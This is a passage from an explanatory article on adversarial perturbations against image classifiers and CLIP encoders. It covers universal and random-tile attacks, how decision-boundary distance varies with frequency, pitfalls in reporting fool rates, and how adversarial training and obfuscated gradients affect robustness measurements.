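Both ratios are rough. The researchers did not look for the smallest universal pattern, so a smaller one might have worked nearly as well, which would lower the ratio. But DeepFool tends to overestimate the distance for individual images, which makes the ratio too low. A universal pattern several tens of times larger than the perturbations fitted to individual images can still fit within a small budget, because those perturbations are so tiny.

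### Newer patterns, and CLIP

Later methods change more labels with the same budget. Lee and colleagues compute a pattern without using photographs. They add the current pattern to random noise, cut out ten regions at random, enlarge them, and rotate, rescale or shuffle them. They then change the pattern to increase the activations in the network's convolutional layers, giving more weight to regions where the pattern has had little effect so far. The table compares their results with those of the 2017 algorithm and of a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues that uses photographs. All the patterns have a budget of 10/255, and each figure is the share of images whose label changed.

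| Network | 2017 algorithm | 2023 method, with photographs | 2025 method, without photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 92.1% | 81.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 94.0% | 85.7% |

A pattern can work this well without photographs, which suggests that much of its effect comes from the network's own filters, regardless of the image. Success varies between networks, though. Lee and colleagues attacked each of nine convolutional networks with patterns computed on that same network, and Inception-v3 was the most resistant, with a fool rate of 65.4%.

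Shared patterns also work on CLIP. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed patterns with a budget of 12/255 on a collection of CLIP image encoders and tested them on nine others, seven of which were vision transformers. At each step, their method favours the encoders that the current pattern fools least and changes the pattern to push those encoders' outputs for the perturbed image away from their outputs for the original.

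The table gives the average share of clean accuracy that the nine encoders lost. This would equal the fool rate if the pattern never corrected an encoder's mistake, but a fixed pattern sometimes will, so the figures may slightly understate the fool rate.

| Encoders available for computing the pattern | ImageNet | Average over eight image collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 69.2% |
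| 32 | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 63.4% | 75.6% |

An attack fitted to each photograph reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to zero at 1/255, so the shared pattern does considerably worse with twelve times the budget. But the shared pattern also has to work on encoders the attacker has never accessed, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of using one pattern for every image. Patterns computed on convolutional encoders did poorly against vision transformers, although patterns computed on vision transformers could also fool convolutional encoders.

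To people, many of the patterns look like buildings mixed with scraps of nonsense text, but the encoders match them with unrelated things, including captions about cheese.

Increasing the budget may help little past a certain point. *LAMP* (2026) applies shared patterns to models that answer questions about several images at once. The attack's success rate rose with the budget up to 12/255 and improved little beyond that.

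### One random pattern of tiles

The patterns so far all took some computation, but Meunier and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes succeed without it. They shifted each tile of an image by +ε or −ε at random and submitted the result once. They tried budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, and described the fool rate at 0.05 as quite high.

Their optimised attacks give an idea of the size of the effect. One version of CMA-ES searches over the same kind of pattern, and its first few queries are close to random. With ε = 0.05 and 30 tiles per side, it fooled VGG-16 on nearly every image, with a median of two queries. If those two queries were effectively random, a single random pattern must fool VGG-16 on at least a quarter of the images, on average. The median was 20 for Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, so a single pattern probably fools them much less often.

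A random pattern doesn't depend on the image it is added to. If random patterns fool VGG-16 on a quarter of the images on average, then at least one fixed pattern must fool it on a quarter or more. Trying random tiles is therefore a crude way to find a universal perturbation.

The same number of tiles worked best for Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 at all the budgets. Inception-v3 resisted the tiles better than the other two. Meunier and colleagues suggest this is because its layers apply filters of several sizes side by side, some of which may be less sensitive to the tiles, but they did not test the idea by changing the filters.

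Filter size is unlikely to explain why the networks share the same best grid. The first filters are 3 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 7 in ResNet-50, yet the same grid worked best for both. Inception-v3 takes larger images, so its best tiles were about a third wider in pixels. The best tile size seems to depend on how much of the picture a tile covers, which suggests that it comes from the content of the photographs used to train the networks.

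### Boundary distance by frequency

Tiles concentrate a perturbation in low spatial frequencies. For random tiles 8 pixels wide, about 60% of the squared ℓ2 length lies in components whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both in the lowest eighth. These make up 1/64 of all components, so random pixel noise has 1.6% of its squared length there. Tiles should therefore be effective if the decision boundary is closer in low-frequency directions than in others.

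Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured this directly in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They split the space of perturbations into bands, each built from a small group of cosine waves of neighbouring frequencies, and ran a version of DeepFool restricted to one band at a time. For each test image, this gave an ℓ2 distance to the boundary in every band, from lowest frequency to highest.

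For ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a small network on MNIST, the distance to the decision boundary was short at low frequencies and much longer at high ones. For a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, it varied far less. Several groups had already reported in 2019 that networks are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added the explanation that the boundary is close only along features the network uses to tell the classes apart.

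The first check used artificial data with 100 coordinates, where one direction separated the classes and the rest was noise. The median distance to the trained network's decision boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in three random directions at right angles to it.

Nobody knows in advance which features are useful in real photographs, so the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the results. For MNIST and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too, though not exactly. If the short low-frequency distances had come only from the architecture of convolutional networks, they would have stayed at low frequencies.

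In another experiment, the researchers removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these images had a distant boundary at high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3% lower. An ordinarily trained network did need the high frequencies, since its accuracy fell to 27.45% when they were removed from the test images. A few more epochs of training on the filtered images moved its high-frequency boundary away.

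These experiments are good evidence that the training data determine the directions in which the boundary is close, but they don't identify the features. Cosine waves match the features only approximately, and when the researchers used random perpendicular directions instead, the differences in distance disappeared. DeepFool's distances are also upper bounds, though an overestimate would have to vary a lot with frequency to produce the observed pattern.

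The same explanation fits universal perturbations. If a network relies on a limited set of features for all its photographs, the shortest paths to the decision boundary will share directions, and a single pattern can exploit many of those directions at once. The explanation also suggests a reason besides image size why using low frequencies sped up the SimBA attack on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the boundary is nearly as close at high frequencies as at low ones, so an attacker gains little by avoiding high frequencies.

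## Checking that a high fool rate is real

A classifier that mislabels many images without any attack can seem to have a high fool rate. Suppose it gets a share e of the test images wrong beforehand, and the attack fools it on a share f of the rest. An experimenter who counts every wrong answer after the attack as a success will report

e + (1 − e)f.

With e = 20% and f = 50%, the reported rate is 60%. The excess over the true rate is e(1 − f), which shrinks toward zero as the attack fools the classifier on more images.

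| True fool rate | Reported if e = 5% | Reported if e = 20% | Reported if e = 50% | Reported if e = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 24% | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 81% | 84% | 90% | 98% |

This way of counting also flattens the curve of fool rate against budget, because it multiplies any rise in f by 1 − e. In the last column, a rise from 20% to 80% appears as a rise from 92% to 98%.

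If the classifier's error rate on clean images is e, the true fool rate is (reported rate − e) ÷ (1 − e), provided the attack never corrects a mistake. A white-box attack rarely does, since it pushes each image away from its correct class, but a perturbation computed on another model sometimes will. It is safer to record each image's predicted label before and after the attack and calculate the fool rate directly.

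### A flat curve on medical images

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* compares four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on skin photographs, tissue samples, retinal images and chest X-rays. The researchers ran seven attacks at five budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255. They attacked the entire test set and defined success as the share of inputs that a network misclassified afterward. The table gives the range of average success rates across the five budgets.

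| Networks attacked | Perturbation computed on | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | The same network | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Convolutional | Another convolutional network | 75.5% | 79.0% |
| Transformers | The same network | 99.5% | 100% |
| Transformers | Another transformer | 91.4% | 92.8% |

A budget 16 times as large made almost no difference to the attacks' success. Across all 3,500 combinations of network, dataset, attack and budget, the correlation between success and the perturbation's ℓ2 length was 0.03. The researchers conclude that success is unrelated to the size of the perturbation.

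However, the researchers used networks trained on ImageNet and did not fine-tune them on the medical images. A network that has never learned to tell tissue types apart should mislabel most tissue samples even without an attack. The paper reports no clean accuracy and no result at ε = 0, so e is unknown. We can therefore only infer from the set-up that clean errors account for much of the reported success.

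For example, if e were 70% for the convolutional networks, the transfer results would imply a true fool rate that rises from 18% to 30%, and the white-box results would imply one between 77% and 80%.

A white-box curve can also be flat because the attack already fools the network on almost every image. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained an undefended network on a 28-by-28-pixel version of the same tissue collection. Its test accuracy fell from 88.20% to 0.47% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a fool rate of 99.5%, which a larger budget could barely raise. So medical classifiers may well be as easy to fool as the flat curves suggest, but the white-box results alone can't show which of the two explanations is right.

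The transfer results are harder to explain without clean errors. Perturbations computed on another model normally need a large budget. At 16/255, the undefended ImageNet models tested by Awad and colleagues still labelled about a third of the images correctly. Yet the transformers' average success rate was above 91% even at the smallest budget, and on the chest X-rays it was 100% when averaged over all five budgets. Six of the seven attacks also had nearly identical transfer rates, between 80.5% and 81.4%, although some were developed to transfer better. Clean errors would produce this pattern, because they depend on neither the budget nor the attack.

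The seventh attack reached a fool rate of 92.3%. It combines the gradients of all the surrogate networks in a family, which probably include the network under attack. If they do, the attack isn't a black-box attack.

Clean errors can't fully explain the high fool rate. In the white-box tests, the one-step attack succeeded on 91.5% of the images and the five iterative attacks on at least 97.7%, so a better attack did produce more errors. The near-zero correlation is little evidence either way, because the ℓ2 length depends mostly on the budget, and any flat curve will therefore give a correlation near zero, whatever made it flat.

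### Four control runs

A few extra runs can catch most of these problems.

| Control | Expected result | What another result suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε = 0, with the rest of the attack program unchanged | Accuracy equals the known clean accuracy, and the fool rate is zero | The count includes clean errors, or the program mishandles the images or labels |
| Random noise that moves every value by +ε or −ε | Few labels change at small budgets | The classifier fails under almost any change, so the attack's choice of direction isn't the cause |
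| A series of budgets, some below one pixel-value step | The fool rate climbs from zero and doesn't fall | A flat line suggests clean errors, and a drop suggests that the attack overshoots |
| ε = 1 | The fool rate is 100% | The attack is broken, or the classifier gives every image the same label |

The run at ε = 0 would settle the question about the medical images. It should go through every stage of the attack program, including normalization and any resizing, because a mistake in one of those stages can look like a successful attack.

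The random noise that an attack is compared with should have the same form as the attack's perturbations. Random noise on single pixels rarely changes a label, but random tiles fool some undefended networks fairly often. An experimenter testing a tiled attack should therefore compare it with random tiles.

At ε = 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so a successful perturbation must exist unless the classifier gives every image the same label. Even ε = 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, a perfect attack leaves it with at most 10% accuracy. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has missed successful perturbations.

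Teymourian and colleagues found that several of their attempts at adversarial training on the tissue samples produced networks that return the most common class for every image. These networks scored exactly 18.64% both on clean images and under every attack. Their fool rate is zero at any budget, but they are useless as classifiers. RobustBench, the public ranking of defended models, orders models by robust accuracy, so a network like this would be ranked on its 18.64% accuracy rather than its zero fool rate.

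### What happens when the boundary moves away

If fool rates are high because images lie close to the decision boundary, moving the boundary farther from the images should lower the rates. This is true by definition for a perfect attack. Testing defended classifiers shows whether it also holds for the attacks researchers use.

Paiton and colleagues also ran their boundary search on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, using the same 100 CIFAR-10 images as for the ordinarily trained one. The table compares the two networks' fool rates.

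| ℓ2 budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 46% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 97% |

After adversarial training, the budget needed to fool the network on nearly every image rose from 0.25 to 2.0. The median distance rose from a little over 0.1 to somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0. Clean accuracy fell from 95.25% to 90.83%.

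The boundary moved away in other directions too. In the tenth direction of the search, the ordinary network's boundary was within 0.5 of every image, while the defended network's boundary was that close to only 4% of them.

On MNIST, the gain was smaller. An ℓ2 budget of 2.0 was enough to fool the classifier on 98% of the images with ordinary training and 30% with adversarial training, but a budget of 4.0 was enough to fool it on 99% even after adversarial training.

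These distances are upper bounds, so a search that worked less well on the defended network could have exaggerated the difference. But the difference is probably mostly real, because the perturbations on the defended network start to resemble the new class. For example, when the network mistakes a boat for a car, the perturbation has added shapes that look like wheels. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, which should make a gradient-based search more reliable.

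Attacks with a fixed ℓ∞ budget produce the same pattern. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small network, PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in several ways. SORA is their version of adversarial training, designed to be fast, and "PGD training" means adversarial training with ten-step PGD. Each SORA row is for a network trained at the budget shown.

| Training | Budget and attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Fool rate |
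| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 8/255, AutoAttack | 92.94% | 0.00% | 100% |
| SORA | 4/255, PGD | 87.85% | 66.86% | 24% |
| SORA | 8/255, PGD | 79.90% | 48.64% | 39% |
| SORA | 8/255, AutoAttack | 79.90% | 43.83% | 45% |
| PGD training | 8/255, AutoAttack | 79.37% | 46.15% | 42% |

Some defended networks do better still: the most robust one compared by Salvatore and colleagues kept more than 70% accuracy at 8/255.

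Adversarial training changes more than the boundary distance, so these comparisons don't completely isolate that distance's effect. But the lower fool rates show that a budget of 8/255 isn't large enough to defeat every classifier.

### When a low fool rate is false

A defence can also lower the measured fool rate without moving the boundary. Gradient attacks use the gradient at the image to find the direction of the boundary. If a defence makes the gradient vanish or point elsewhere, the attack fails even though the boundary is as close as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in their 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

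Such a defence can arise by accident. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes eleven passes through the network for each batch, so researchers often use the fast gradient sign method instead, which takes two. This sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to about zero within a few epochs while accuracy under the one-step attack climbs.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed step size. Training uses perturbed images at only one distance from the originals, so the network can lower its loss by classifying those images correctly without doing so for the points in between. Along the attack direction, the loss rises and then falls. A one-step attack skips the high-loss region and ends at a point the network classifies correctly, while PGD takes smaller steps and reaches the misclassified points in between.

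The table shows accuracy under attack for two CIFAR-10 networks, both trained at a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was about 84% for the network trained with the one-step attack and 79% for the one trained with PGD.

| Test budget | One-step training: one-step attack | One-step training: PGD | PGD training: one-step attack | PGD training: PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3/255 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
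| 5/255 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| 9/255 | 58.1% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| 13/255 | 49.3% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 30.3% |
| 17/255 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |

An experimenter who tested the first network only with the one-step attack at 5/255 would wrongly conclude that it can't be fooled. Testing at several budgets would reveal the mistake, because accuracy jumps from 38.2% to 91.3% as the budget grows. The second network's accuracy falls steadily under both attacks, as it should.

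At 5/255, the first network is also more accurate under attack than on clean images, so the attack must be correcting some of its mistakes. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, one-step training produced a network with 36.61% accuracy on clean images, 88.21% under the one-step attack, and zero under AutoAttack. The usual conversion from robust accuracy to fool rate would give −141% for the one-step attack, which is impossible.

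Partial failures are easier to miss, because even PGD can make a network look robust. The next table gives fool rates at 8/255 for networks trained on the tissue samples, calculated from average accuracies over three training runs. AAER is a single-step method from 2024 meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

| Training | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
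| Ordinary | 86% | 99% | 99.5% |
| AAER | 22% | 71% | 98% |
| SORA | 35% | 49% | 58% |
| PGD training | 26% | 30% | 35% |

AAER is the best defence in the table against the one-step attack, but it is hardly better than no defence against AutoAttack. The results for PGD training differ least between attacks, as expected for a network whose gradients point fairly accurately towards the decision boundary.

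SORA tries to avoid the failure by varying the size of the step. At each update, it compares how steeply the loss rises along the attack direction at the end of the step with how steeply it rose at the start. Call the ratio r. If the slope changes at a constant rate, a step of size α reaches the top of the rise when r = 0, and in general the top is at

α ÷ (1 − r).

If the slope has halved by the end of the step, for example, the loss peaks at twice the step's length. SORA replaces α in this formula with a fixed value of 0.02, averages r over recent batches, and caps the result at twice the budget. It then gives each pixel value a random step between zero and that limit, so the network can't adapt to one distance. On CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at the cap for almost all of training. On the tissue samples, it kept changing, which fits with single-step methods having more difficulty there.

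Teymourian and colleagues also use the cosine similarity between the gradients at the start and end of the step as a warning sign of catastrophic overfitting. It is close to 1 while the loss is nearly linear and drops towards zero when the overfitting sets in. In one training run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under the one-step attack.

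For a finished classifier, a more direct check is to run an attack that uses no gradients. An attacker with the gradient can do anything an attacker without it can, so a white-box attack that fools the classifier less often than a black-box one must be missing adversarial examples. This happened with the defended CIFAR-10 network in the tile experiments. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which never computes the gradient, because a defence that only hides the gradient gives no direct protection against it.
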